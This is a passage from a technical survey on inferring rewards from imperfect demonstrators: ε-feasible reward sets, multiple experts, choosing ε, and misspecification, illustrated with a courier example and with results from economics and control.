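
The same paper describes a "bitter lesson" about using the expert's log alone. If the expert is deterministic, the log contains no data on where other actions lead. A reward is then certain to be feasible only if the expert's action has the highest immediate reward in every state the expert visits. This is because the data are always consistent with another action leading to exactly the same future as the expert's action. In that case, the action with the higher immediate reward is better.

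The worst-case verdict cannot confirm many sensible explanations of behaviour. Suppose a student studies every evening. Under one candidate reward, parties are more enjoyable than studying, but studying leads to a better job. The log contains no parties, so we cannot rule out that the student would have got the same job even if they had gone to parties, and the verdict cannot confirm the candidate.

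Allowing for ε relaxes this condition slightly. In the environment where both actions lead to the same future, the student's loss is the total weight of study evenings in the occupancy measure times the extra immediate reward of a party. If that weight is 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the immediate reward of a party can be higher by at most 0.1. A second log helps more, because once the data show that parties lead to a different future, a reward can give parties the higher immediate reward and still be certain to be feasible.

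### A linear program for the expert's log alone

Kim and colleagues face the same shortage of data in their 2024 linear program, which uses only N recorded runs of the expert. The program describes a set of acceptable rewards instead of testing one candidate at a time.

The program represents other policies by reweighting the log. If a policy visits a state-action pair three times as often as the expert, that pair gets a weight of 3. The expert's weights are all 1. For the weights to describe a real policy, the visits to each state must balance the visits arriving from the start and from earlier states. Even real policies fail this condition slightly when the frequencies are estimated, so the program allows an imbalance of up to σ. This limit is chosen so that policies with weights of at most B remain in the comparison with high probability.

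A second tolerance, g, is the slack mentioned earlier, which covers both the expert's suboptimality and sampling error. The program accepts a reward if no set of weights, including slightly unbalanced ones, beats the expert's estimated return by more than g. Increasing σ makes a reward harder to accept because the expert is compared with more alternatives, while increasing g makes it easier.

For an accepted reward, the paper proves that with probability at least 1 − 3δ no policy with weights of at most B beats the expert by more than

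g + (1 + B)γᴴ + (1 − γᴴ)√(2 log(1/δ) / N) + B(1 − γᴴ)√(2SK log(2/δ) / N).

The term with γᴴ accounts for the cutoff at the end of each recorded run, and the square-root terms account for sampling error in the expert's return and in the environment. The bound can be very loose. In the paper's experiments, with 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.95 and runs of 20 steps, the γᴴ term is already about 1.08 for B = 2, however many runs there are, on a scale where no gap can exceed 2. For B = 10 and 95% confidence, getting that term below 0.01 requires runs of 137 steps, and getting the last term down to 0.01 requires about 190 million such runs. The experimental results were much better than one would expect from the bound. With the 20-step runs, the program's rewards generally led to behaviour closer to optimal than rewards from a maximum-likelihood method did.

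Like the threshold ε − α, the theorem limits how badly the expert can do under an accepted reward, but it does not guarantee that the program accepts the true reward. In the experiments, g is at most 0.01/√N, or about 0.0003 for 1,000 runs. An observer who believes the expert's gap may be as large as 0.01 would need a much larger g to be confident that the program accepts the true reward.

The guarantee also holds only against policies that stay on state-action pairs the expert visits, because reweighting the log cannot represent any others. The theorem does not state this restriction. The program sets the reward of every unrecorded pair to zero. For the courier, who never takes B, it will therefore accept a reward of −0.5 for A and 0 for B in all weather, given a long enough log and any positive g. Always taking B beats the courier by 0.5 under this reward, but no reweighting can represent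 that policy because every trip in the log is on route A. The ordinary consistency test would reject the reward, because it compares the courier with policies that take B.

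## Do several imperfect demonstrators narrow the set of plausible rewards?

The log of one courier leaves many rewards plausible, above all in storms, where its choices hardly affect its return. A second demonstrator who pursues the same reward but behaves differently can rule some of them out. Suppose the observer declares a level ε_k for each demonstrator k, which is an upper limit on that demonstrator's gap under the true reward. A reward is then plausible only if it respects every limit:

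R = {r in the class : SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k}.

The rewards compatible with every demonstrator form the intersection of the demonstrators' separate ε-feasible sets. If each demonstrator's ε is large enough, the true reward is in all of these sets. Adding a demonstrator can remove rewards from the intersection but cannot add any.

Adding demonstrators takes little extra computation. Kim and colleagues show that all demonstrators can share one upper limit v in the linear program, because the best achievable return depends on the reward, not the demonstrator. Each additional demonstrator adds one gap inequality. To test a single candidate reward, the observer computes the best return once, compares it with each demonstrator's return, and rejects the candidate if any demonstrator fails the test.

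The courier who always takes A has a level of 0.01, and this courier's log leaves about 50% of the square of possible pairs (x, y). A second courier takes B only in storms and has a level of 0.002. The second courier's gap is 0.99 · max(0, x) + 0.01 · max(0, −y), so x can be at most about 0.002 and y must be at least −0.2. Together, the two logs leave 30% of the square, including the true pair (−0.5, 0.2).

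Nearly all of this reduction comes from the second courier, whose log alone would leave 30%. The first courier's level is too loose to limit y at all. If that level were also 0.002, either log alone would leave 30% and both together 10%, because one requires y ≤ 0.2 and the other y ≥ −0.2. When two demonstrators choose differently in some state, both choices can be optimal only if they are equally good. The demonstrators' levels limit how much the disagreement can matter, because demonstrator 1 cannot beat demonstrator 2 by more than ε₂, and demonstrator 2 cannot beat demonstrator 1 by more than ε₁.

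### Sizes and rankings

These shares count rewards of different sizes separately, even if they rank all policies the same way. If every level is positive, the observer can scale down any reward that fails until it meets all of them, however many demonstrators there are. The intersection then contains a reward for every possible ranking of the policies.

Limits on the relative gap do narrow the set of plausible rankings. Under the true reward, the first courier's relative gap is about 0.004 and the second's is 0, so a threshold of 0.005 for both keeps the true reward in the set. At that threshold, about 32% of the directions in the square remain plausible with the first courier alone, and about 15% with both.

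The margins that Kim and colleagues require between pairs of demonstrators also limit shrinking, and these margins add up along a chain of demonstrators. If the first of three demonstrators beats the second by at least 0.05 and the second beats the third by at least 0.1, the best and worst returns must differ by at least 0.15 under every remaining reward.

Kim and colleagues also consider requiring a slack of at least m in the Bellman inequality for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. A policy with total occupancy w on such pairs then has a gap of at least mw minus the smallest level. Neither courier takes B on ordinary days, so with m = 0.1 the policy of always taking B has a gap of at least 0.099 − 0.002 = 0.097. This constraint doesn't require comparing demonstrators, but imposing it means assuming that whatever no demonstrator does is bad. It can exclude the true reward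 if every demonstrator has overlooked the same good action.

### Suboptimal experts alongside an optimal one

The effect of an extra expert is easiest to see when another expert is exactly optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the conference version of their work on racing drivers, give an explicit description of the plausible set for this case. A reward must still fit the recipe for the optimal expert, with a penalty ζ(s, a) for each action that this expert never takes. Each suboptimal expert i then limits these penalties. For every starting state s₀,

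Σ Nᵢ(s | s₀) πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ,

where the sum runs over all states and over the actions that the optimal expert never plays. Nᵢ(s | s₀) is the expected discounted number of visits that expert i makes to s after starting in s₀, and ξᵢ is the limit on its unnormalised loss from any state.

The optimal expert's choices show that the actions it avoids are no better than the ones it takes, but not how much worse they are. If another expert takes an avoided action and still does fairly well, that limits how much worse the action can be. Starting in s counts as one visit, so the difference ζ(s, a) is at most ξᵢ / πᵢ(a | s). This bound is ξᵢ if the expert always takes the action, and 100ξᵢ if it takes the action 1% of the time, unless the general maximum of 1/(1 − γ) is lower.

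So an extra expert narrows the set of plausible rewards only where it departs from the optimal one, and only if its ξ is below 1/(1 − γ). In an example with two actions, the optimal expert takes the first and the other expert takes the second, so the rewards must satisfy 0 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. With ξ = 0.5, adding the other expert reduces the plausible share of the unit square from 50% to 37.5%.

The courier who takes B only in storms is exactly optimal under the true reward. An observer who knows this can infer that x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, which leaves 25% of the square. If the observer also knows that the courier who always takes A loses at most 0.2 in any weather, then y is at most 0.2 and the share falls to 5%. The second courier's log adds no information about x, since both couriers take A on ordinary days.

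This reduction also concerns the sizes of rewards. Any reward that makes the optimal expert optimal can be scaled down until it meets the other experts' limits, so those experts rule out none of the remaining rankings. The sizes still help predict how the optimal expert would respond to a change. For instance, if y is at most 0.2, a storm surcharge of 0.3 on route B would make the optimal courier switch to A.

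Poiani and colleagues also consider experts whose loss is known to be at least ξ. The worst of these experts are the most informative, because they show that an avoided action has a large penalty. If a deterministic expert loses exactly ξ from every state, then ζ equals (1 − γ)ξ for each avoided action it takes, and enough such experts would determine all the penalties. But such an expert must err in every state, and the courier who always takes A doesn't, because it loses nothing on ordinary days.

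### More experts do not reduce the data needed

Although extra experts shrink the set, they don't make it easier to learn. Poiani and colleagues let the observer query any state and action. Each query returns a sampled next state and one sampled action from every expert. With S states and K actions, recovering the set to accuracy α with probability 1 − δ takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of

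SK (S + log(1/δ)) / (α²(1 − γ)²)

queries, which is also the requirement with the optimal expert alone. Let π_min be the lowest probability with which any suboptimal expert takes an action that it takes at all, and let ξ be the largest limit. If q = ξ/π_min is below 1, there are also problems that need at least on the order of

q² S log(1/δ) / (α² π_min)

queries. The difficulty is that a rare action's ceiling depends on one divided by its probability, so a small error in the estimated probability moves the ceiling a long way. A simple algorithm that queries every pair equally often matches the larger of the two bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when ξ is at most π_min.

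With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the bound from rare actions can exceed the single-expert bound only if the rarest action has a probability below about 1 in 870. For moderately random experts, the main difficulty is still learning the environment and the optimal expert's policy.

The same paper uses a forest-management problem of this size as an illustration. The experts are the successive policies that a planning algorithm produces as it converges to the optimum. In many state-action pairs, their limits reduce the maximum penalty from 10 to a much lower value. However, the experimenters calculated each ξ from the true reward, which a real observer doesn't have.

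### Doing without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues study the case where nobody demonstrates the optimal policy. They aim to use only imperfect demonstrators to recover the feasible set that an optimal demonstrator would have given.

They assume that every reward in a target set makes the unseen policy optimal, and that the declared levels exclude none of these rewards. This is the usual ε-optimality assumption for each demonstrator if the set contains only the true reward, but it is much stronger if the set contains every reward that makes the unseen policy optimal. For example, taking B only in storms is optimal whenever x ≤ 0 and y is between 0 and 1, so the courier who always takes A can have a gap of up to 0.01 under these rewards. A level of 0.002 for this courier keeps the true reward but excludes most of the others.

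Under this assumption, a new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when its level is below its largest gap across the rewards still in the set. For example, the first courier's log, with a level of 0.01, allows the reward with x ≈ 0.0101 and y = −1. The second courier's gap under this reward is 0.02, so its log removes at least this reward if its level is below 0.02.

Finding the largest gap can be hard in a big problem, so Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition based on coverage. Let n be the number of state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators visit, and let w be the newcomer's total occupancy on all other pairs. For rewards that sum to 1, the set shrinks if the new level is below w/n. The proof uses one reward, which pays 1/n for each visited pair and nothing elsewhere. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators are all optimal and the newcomer's gap is w/n. If the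 reward paid 1 instead of 1/n, the condition would be a level below w, which the second courier meets because w = 0.01. The condition guarantees that at least this reward is removed, but not that the set becomes much smaller.

To measure how close the intersection comes to the target, Kim and colleagues ask how large the unseen optimal policy's gap can be under any reward that remains. One bound depends on how near the demonstrators are to that policy. Average their occupancy measures with any weights, and average their levels with the same weights. Then, for every remaining reward,

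gap of the optimal policy ≤ averaged level + distance,

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the averaged occupancy measure and the optimal one. The averaged behaviour has a gap of at most the averaged level, because returns are linear, and the optimal policy cannot earn less than it by more than the distance.

For the courier who always takes A and has a level of 0.002, the distance is 0.02 and the bound is 0.022. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound needs only half the distance, because the differences sum to zero. This lowers the bound to 0.012, the exact worst case.

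The bound holds for the remaining rewards even if the levels are wrong, but if the levels are too low, the true reward may not be among them. The bound is also of little use when all the demonstrators are poor. In a one-step task with a deterministic optimum, half the distance is the frequency of wrong choices, and averaging several demonstrators only averages those frequencies.

### How poor demonstrators can rule out wrong rewards

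A demonstrator who makes many mistakes can still be informative if their declared level is tight. Suppose a trip starts at one of three equally likely junctions and ends after the driver takes either a road or a shortcut. Every shortcut is worth 1 and every road 0. Each of three drivers knows one shortcut and takes the road at the other two junctions, so each has a gap of 2/3, which is also their declared level.

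A candidate that reverses the rewards at junction 1 but is right about the other two fails, because under it the driver who knows the first shortcut would be wrong at all three junctions, a gap of 1. That driver's known mistakes at junctions 2 and 3 already use up the whole allowance, which leaves no room for another at junction 1. The other two drivers have gaps of only 1/3 under this candidate and would not have excluded it.

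Kim and colleagues turn this into a bound that doesn't require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. Suppose the optimal policy's gap exceeds τ under some candidate reward. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′ under which the optimal policy has no gap. The demonstrator's gap under r′ must lie between ε_k − τ and ε_k, so that its level ε_k has little slack. The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator must also be larger under the candidate than under r′. Then, under the candidate, some policy beats the optimal one by more than τ, and the optimal one beats the demonstrator by more than ε_k − τ. Together these leads exceed ε_k, so the candidate fails. If every such candidate has a suitable demonstrator and reference reward, the optimal policy's gap is at most τ under all the rewards that remain. When τ is positive and a slightly stronger version of the condition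 holds, a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

That condition is very demanding because it must also hold for candidates that reverse every preference. Suppose a candidate assigns a reward of 1 to every road and 0 to every shortcut. Each driver's gap is only 1/3, so the candidate passes, although the truly optimal policy is the worst possible under this candidate, with a gap of 1. The argument cannot exclude this candidate because it works only if the truly optimal policy outperforms some demonstrator under the candidate reward.

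The same difficulty arises whenever the optimal policy avoids an action that another policy could take often. If a reward is positive for that action and zero for all others, the optimal policy's return is zero, and no demonstrator's return can be lower. So τ must be at least the highest frequency at which any policy can take the action. If the demonstrators also avoid the action, their levels may still exclude such a reward directly, but the theorem does not cover this case.

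### Experiments with portals and arithmetic

The grid experiment of Kim and colleagues has the same structure as the three junctions. An agent starts at a random position on a 20 × 20 grid and heads for one corner. Twenty portals offer shortcuts that the agent can take by using a special action at the entrance. Each demonstrator knows only some of the portals and acts as if the others did not exist.

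In one version, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so each new demonstrator is better than the last and the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single portal, so adding demonstrators increases coverage but not quality. The observer sees 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator, with γ = 0.95. The comparison method, a maximum-entropy model, fits one reward to all the logs. For each method, the table gives the optimal policy's gap under the selected reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

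| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With one demonstrator, the two versions are the same experiment, so the differences of 0.03 to 0.04 between them indicate how much the results vary by chance. The intersection method's improvements are far larger.

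The maximum-entropy model hardly improves in the second version because it favours whatever most demonstrators do, and at each portal all but one do the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a nearly perfect demonstrator in the data. In their construction, one demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions, and many others always take the worse one. The bad demonstrators have a level of 1, which excludes no rewards, so they don't affect the result of the intersection method. But every log affects the likelihood. If everyone has an inverse temperature of 1, two bad demonstrators are enough for the model to rate the worse action higher by more than 0.5.

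A similar proof concerns methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators. It is less convincing because the ranking data omit the comparison between the best and middling demonstrators, which would have favoured the right action.

The measure in the table has a serious weakness, because a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The intersection method guards against this by selecting the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most on average, but a lower score could still partly reflect a flatter reward. The relative gap, or the true return of a policy trained on the selected reward, would distinguish a more accurate reward from a flatter one. The score also describes only the selected reward, whereas the theorems concern the worst reward in the set.

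The bound for poor demonstrators cannot explain the fall to 0.043 in the second version, although Kim and colleagues say it predicts this result. In this grid, a policy can walk to a central square and repeat the portal action there forever, where it has no effect. The optimal policy never takes that action, but this policy gives it an occupancy of about 0.61, so τ cannot be below 0.61. Other possible explanations for the fall include the levels excluding bad rewards directly and the way the method selects a reward.

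Every demonstrator in the grid has a declared level of 0.1, whether it knows one portal or all twenty. The theory uses rewards that sum to 1, and the appendix gives no other scale for the grid, so 0.1 presumably refers to that scale. On that scale, 0.1 is a loose limit for rewards spread over many state-action pairs. The paper doesn't report the demonstrators' true gaps, so it is unclear whether the declared levels keep the true reward among the plausible ones. Stopping each run after 40 steps also leaves out up to 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the occupancy, which can make a demonstrator look worse than it is.

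The choice of baselines limits the comparison further. The maximum-entropy model gives all demonstrators an inverse temperature of 1, whereas Beliaev and Pedarsani's method estimates who is more skilled. Kim and colleagues leave the ranking method out of the grid results, saying that it performs worse and needs an ordering of the demonstrators, but the first version of the experiment has a natural ordering. The results support the intersection method over one simple likelihood model, but they don't show how it compares with stronger alternatives.

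The second experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task is an arithmetic question that requires one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scores the correct answer and a copy with one wrong tool name, and it wins if the correct answer scores higher. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, the win rate is 0.702 for the intersection method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, where random scores would give 0.5. The intersection method's win rate rises from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

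Unlike the gap in the grid, the win rate doesn't depend on the size of the scores, and a constant reward never wins. But the intersection method also uses a baseline answer, the correct answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown". A demonstrator's answer differs from this baseline only where the demonstrator used the right tool. Raising the demonstrators' scores above the baseline's therefore teaches the model to prefer correct tool names, even without limits on the gaps. The level of 0.1 has no clear meaning here either, because it applies to a learned advantage with no fixed scale. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works on this task, but not how much the ε constraints contribute.

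### One demonstrator in several environments

An observer with only one demonstrator can narrow the set of rewards further by watching it in other environments. The courier's choices in storms reveal little about its reward because storms are rare. In a town where half the days are stormy, a level of 0.01 would allow an average loss of only 0.02 per storm, instead of 1. The courier's choices there would show which route is better in a storm, unless the difference is very small. The observer has to assume that the courier pursues the same reward in both towns and is also ε-optimal in the second.

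*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a sequence of such tasks with an exactly optimal human. The human has a fixed, unknown reward for each state, and each task adds its own known reward. For example, an autonomous car might receive a known reward for parking, while the unknown reward covers courtesy to other road users. Two unknown rewards lead to the same behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. The known rewards fix the scale, and the changing environments remove the ambiguity due to shaping.

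An observer who can choose the tasks needs very few demonstrations. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at 0. In every other state, the observer adds a known reward to the unknown one, and the human either stays forever or moves to the reference state. The choice shows whether the sum of the two rewards is above or below 0. By adjusting the known rewards after each demonstration, the observer halves the range of possible values in every state at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them all to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. In the same way, an observer could find x by varying the toll on route A until the courier switches.

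This efficiency depends on exact optimality. With S states, the human starts in each of the other S − 1 equally often, so a mistake in one of them lowers the expected return by only 1/(S − 1) of the loss when starting there. An ε-optimal human can therefore choose wrongly in a state if that loss is at most ε(S − 1). With 101 states and ε = 0.01, that limit is 1, and the search could go badly wrong in any one state. Starting every run in the same state would reduce the limit to ε, but the observer would need separate demonstrations for each state.

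If the observer cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues have an agent propose a policy for each one. The human demonstrates the optimal policy only when the agent makes a mistake, meaning that its loss exceeds a tolerance α. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. The human's policy has a larger advantage over the agent's under the true reward than under the central one, so each demonstration lets the agent discard half of the ellipsoid. With D unknown reward values, the agent makes at most 2D(D + 1) log(4√D/α) mistakes, or about 1,065 for D = 10 and α = 0.1. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of D log(1/α) mistakes.

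This argument is more robust to an imperfect human than the halving search is. Suppose the human's demonstration is within ε of the best return, and α is larger than ε. When the agent's loss exceeds α, the human still beats the agent by more than α − ε. The agent therefore discards the half that doesn't contain the true reward, and the bound holds with α − ε in place of α. The human must still recognise when the agent's loss exceeds α.

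An agent can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. If the environment is fixed and only the known rewards vary, the agent can learn about the unknown reward only where different policies lead to different visits. For example, the courier's route doesn't affect the weather, so varying the tolls would not show how much the courier dislikes storms.

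## How should ε be chosen, and what happens if it is wrong?

The courier's gap under the true reward is 0.002, so the test keeps that reward if ε is at least 0.002 and rejects it otherwise. If ε is larger than necessary, the assumption that the courier is ε-optimal still holds, because ε is only an upper limit on the gap, but more wrong rewards pass. The assumption is false if ε is too small, and the error may not be detectable from the log because many other rewards still pass, including constant ones.

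Underestimating ε slightly does little harm to an observer who describes the whole ε-feasible set. Suppose ε is 5% below the expert's true gap. Mixing 95% of the true reward with 5% of the constant reward 0.5 lowers the gap by exactly 5%, so the mixture is in the set, and it differs from the true reward by at most 0.025 at any state-action pair. But an observer who tests the true reward will reject it. If the limit is on the relative gap, scaling the reward down doesn't change the result. The courier's relative gap is 0.004, so a threshold of 0.003 rejects the true reward at every scale.

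### The smallest ε that fits

It is tempting to let the data choose ε. For a class C of rewards, the smallest ε at which some reward fits is

ε_min = min over r in C of SubOpt(r, d_E).

The linear program can find ε_min by treating ε as an unknown and minimising it. If the reward class C contains every reward between 0 and 1, ε_min is always 0, because constant rewards fit any expert. So ε_min is informative only when C is restricted.

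Suppose the observer knows that x = −0.5 and that route B avoids a street that floods, so y is at least 0.1. The courier, who always takes A, has a gap of 0.01y under these rewards. The smallest ε that fits is therefore 0.001, at y = 0.1. But the true y is 0.2, which makes the true gap 0.002. An observer who sets ε to 0.001 will reject the true reward and conclude that y is exactly 0.1.

If the class contains the true reward, ε_min can't exceed the expert's true gap, because the true reward is one of the rewards minimised over. ε_min is then a lower bound for ε, but the log isn't enough to tell how far above it the true gap lies. If the class excludes the true reward, ε_min can exceed the true gap, because it measures how well the best reward in the class fits the behaviour rather than how well the expert did. For example, had the true y been −0.1, the courier would have made no mistakes,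 yet the observer who assumed y ≥ 0.1 would still have found an ε_min of 0.001.

### Shoppers who waste part of their budget

Economists faced this problem when testing whether people's purchases maximise a utility function. Suppose apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1 in the first week, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves, again for 10. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 8. If more food is always better, each basket must be strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

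In the early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how serious such a contradiction is. A basket counts as one the shopper turned down only if its cost is at most e times what the shopper spent, where e is the same for every purchase. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In this example it is 0.8, so the purchases make sense if the shopper may waste up to 20% of each budget. In 1990 Hal Varian used such indices to measure goodness of fit, and allowed a separate factor for each purchase, which shows where the waste occurs.

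The quantity 1 − e corresponds to ε_min. Requiring that more is better excludes constant utility functions, which would otherwise explain any purchases. Because the index measures waste in money, rescaling the utility function doesn't change it. But like ε_min, the index measures only fit, so a shopper who always buys an expensive medicine in the false belief that it works can have a perfect index of 1.

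### Bidders whose values and errors are both unknown

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer the reward and the size of the error together. They study advertisers who bid repeatedly for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. An advertiser has an unknown value v for each click. Its error is its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned per auction with the best single bid, chosen in hindsight and used throughout. For an alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the resulting change in clicks per auction and ΔC(b′) the change in payment. A pair (v, ε) fits the record if

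v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

This is the consistency test with v as the candidate reward and only fixed bids as witness policies. The inequalities are linear in v and ε, so the pairs (v, ε) that satisfy them form a convex set, and each ε allows an interval of values for v.

Suppose an advertiser keeps changing its bid. A high fixed bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 0.03 more. A low fixed bid would have brought 0.02 fewer clicks and saved 0.05. If v is the advertiser's value per click, the first comparison requires v ≤ 1.5 + 50ε, and the second requires v ≥ 2.5 − 50ε. No value satisfies both when ε is below 0.01, and only v = 2 does when ε is exactly 0.01. At ε = 0.02, any value from 1.5 to 2.5 does. If the true value is 2.4, the advertiser's regret is 0.018, and an observer who picks the value with the smallest regret will wrongly estimate it as 2.

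This problem is easier than inferring a whole reward function because there is only one unknown number and payments in money fix its scale, so the observer can't make a bad value fit by shrinking it. Regret also differs slightly from the suboptimality gap, which is never negative because it compares the expert with all policies. Regret can be negative because a bidder who reacts to the market may do better than every fixed bid.

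Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. To compare ads, they used a relative error δ, the fraction by which the advertiser's earnings fell short of those from the best fixed bid. For each ad, they chose the value per click that made δ smallest. This smallest δ was almost zero for about 30% of the ads in an account and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.4 for the rest. The estimates imply that advertisers typically bid about 60% of what a click is worth to them. The data don't include the advertisers' true values per click, so they can't be used to check whether the smallest error is close to the real one.

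A less strict rule is to treat values with lower regret as more likely, rather than choosing the value with the lowest regret. According to the survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Nisan and Noti applied this rule in 2017 to several experiments with human subjects, and it predicted behaviour better than classical models.

The survey also describes a case where the smallest error is misleading. A regulator wants to check whether a seller's pricing algorithm is competitive, which here means that the seller would gain little by replacing any of its prices with another wherever it used that price. The regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, so it assumes the costs under which this gain, the seller's regret, is smallest. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), this audit passed some sellers it should have caught, because costs higher than the true ones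 gave a smaller regret and made their high prices look competitive.

### Control problems with approximately optimal trajectories

Control engineers use a condition that is almost the same as the linear program for the ε-feasible set. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, consider a system whose state x changes continuously at a rate f(x, u), where u is the control. They look for a running cost l(x, u) that explains recorded trajectories. A trajectory is ε-optimal under l if some function v of time and state satisfies three conditions:

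l + ∂v/∂t + (∂v/∂x) · f ≥ 0 for every time, state and control,

v = 0 at the permitted end states,

the integral of l + ∂v/∂t + (∂v/∂x) · f along the trajectory is at most ε.

The first two conditions, like the Bellman inequalities, make v a bound. Because l is a cost, v is a lower bound on the total cost of any trajectory. The third condition, the gap inequality, ensures that the recorded trajectory's total cost exceeds this bound by at most ε.

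Trivial costs fit here too. If the control sets the speed, so that f = u, the cost l = −2xu is the rate at which x² falls. Every trajectory from x₀ to 0 then has a total cost of x₀², whatever path it takes. This cost is a potential-based shaping of a zero cost. To exclude such costs, Pauwels and colleagues require the left side of the first condition to integrate to 1 over a chosen region.

Minimising ε can favour the wrong cost function. One reason is overfitting, as when an observer tests a cost function on the same log used to infer it. For any finite set of recorded points, some cost function fits with ε = 0.

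A second reason appears in their simplest experiment, where a point must leave the segment from −1 to 1 as fast as possible. The true cost is 1 per unit of time, and the data are 100 optimal choices. The true v is 1 − |x|, which has a sharp corner at the centre that the program's polynomials approximate badly. The true cost therefore needs a fairly large ε, while many wrong costs fit with ε = 0, including a family that reflects only the fact that the point always moves at full speed. Since the expert made no errors, the ε that the true cost needs comes entirely from the observer's approximation.

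Their remedy is to minimise ε plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients of l, which favours simple costs. With a well-chosen penalty, the program recovered the true cost in this problem and, with good accuracy, in the two-dimensional ones. It failed without the penalty. A follow-up, *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017), minimises ε alone but restricts the cost more tightly and normalises it. It recovers the cost exactly in four test problems. In both papers, a small ε is not enough to recover the true cost, and success also depends on what the observer assumes about it.

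### Why behaviour alone cannot supply ε

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a general reason why such assumptions are necessary. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Behaviour doesn't determine the pair. The courier who always takes A might be maximising a reward under which A is always better, might have the opposite reward and always choose the worst route, or might care about nothing and take A from habit.

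Observing the person in more environments doesn't reveal which reward they have, because someone who minimises the opposite reward behaves exactly like someone who maximises the original in every environment. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't separate these two cases either, since a rule for minimising is about as short as a rule for maximising. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even with a reasonable preference for simple explanations, the observer cannot distinguish the true pair of reward and decision rule from others that would lead to very bad decisions. They conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions, which observations alone can't provide.

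A limit on ε is an assumption of this kind, and it does exclude some of the explanations. Reversing a reward exchanges the best and worst policies, so

relative gap under −r = 1 − relative gap under r.

The courier's relative gap is 0.004 under the true reward and 0.996 under its opposite. Because the relative gaps for a reward and its opposite sum to 1, any threshold below one half rejects at least one of them. A limit on the plain gap is weaker, because the opposite reward still passes if it is scaled down enough.

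The courier can be right or wrong to take A in storms and still satisfy the assumption. We also can't infer ε from the log. The log determines the expert's gap under each candidate reward, but we would need to know which candidate is true to find the actual gap.

### How sensitive inference is to a wrong model of the expert

An observer could try to avoid choosing ε by using a more detailed model of behaviour, such as the Boltzmann model, but that model may be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, examines which errors each of the standard models can tolerate. According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, one of its results is that an observer who assumes a Boltzmann expert and has unlimited data recovers the correct set of optimal policies only if the real expert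 takes optimal actions most frequently. The courier does not meet this condition during storms.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give necessary and sufficient conditions for the expert's behaviour to differ from the assumed model without the error in the inferred reward exceeding a chosen threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

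For example, a Boltzmann expert with β = 10 takes B 50.25% of the time if B is better by 0.001, and 49.75% of the time if B is worse by 0.001. A disturbance that shifts behaviour by half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This is the largest possible error if the reward is judged by how it ranks policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. They consider an observer who estimates the parameters θ of a reward by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the observer's model of the expert by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities of each action agree and grows as the expert's choices become more surprising under the model. In environments with continuous actions, for any model,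 any recorded data and any positive divergence, there is an expert within that divergence for whom the recorded actions are the most likely, but the observer's estimate of that expert's parameters has a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values.

The proof changes the expert's probabilities only around the exact actions in the data. Because actions are continuous, this hardly affects the divergence but greatly changes the likelihood. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to be biased in exactly this way.

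Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in θ, for both the expert and the model. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures the strength of the concavity and the average is over the states that the expert visits. Better models therefore guarantee better rewards. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

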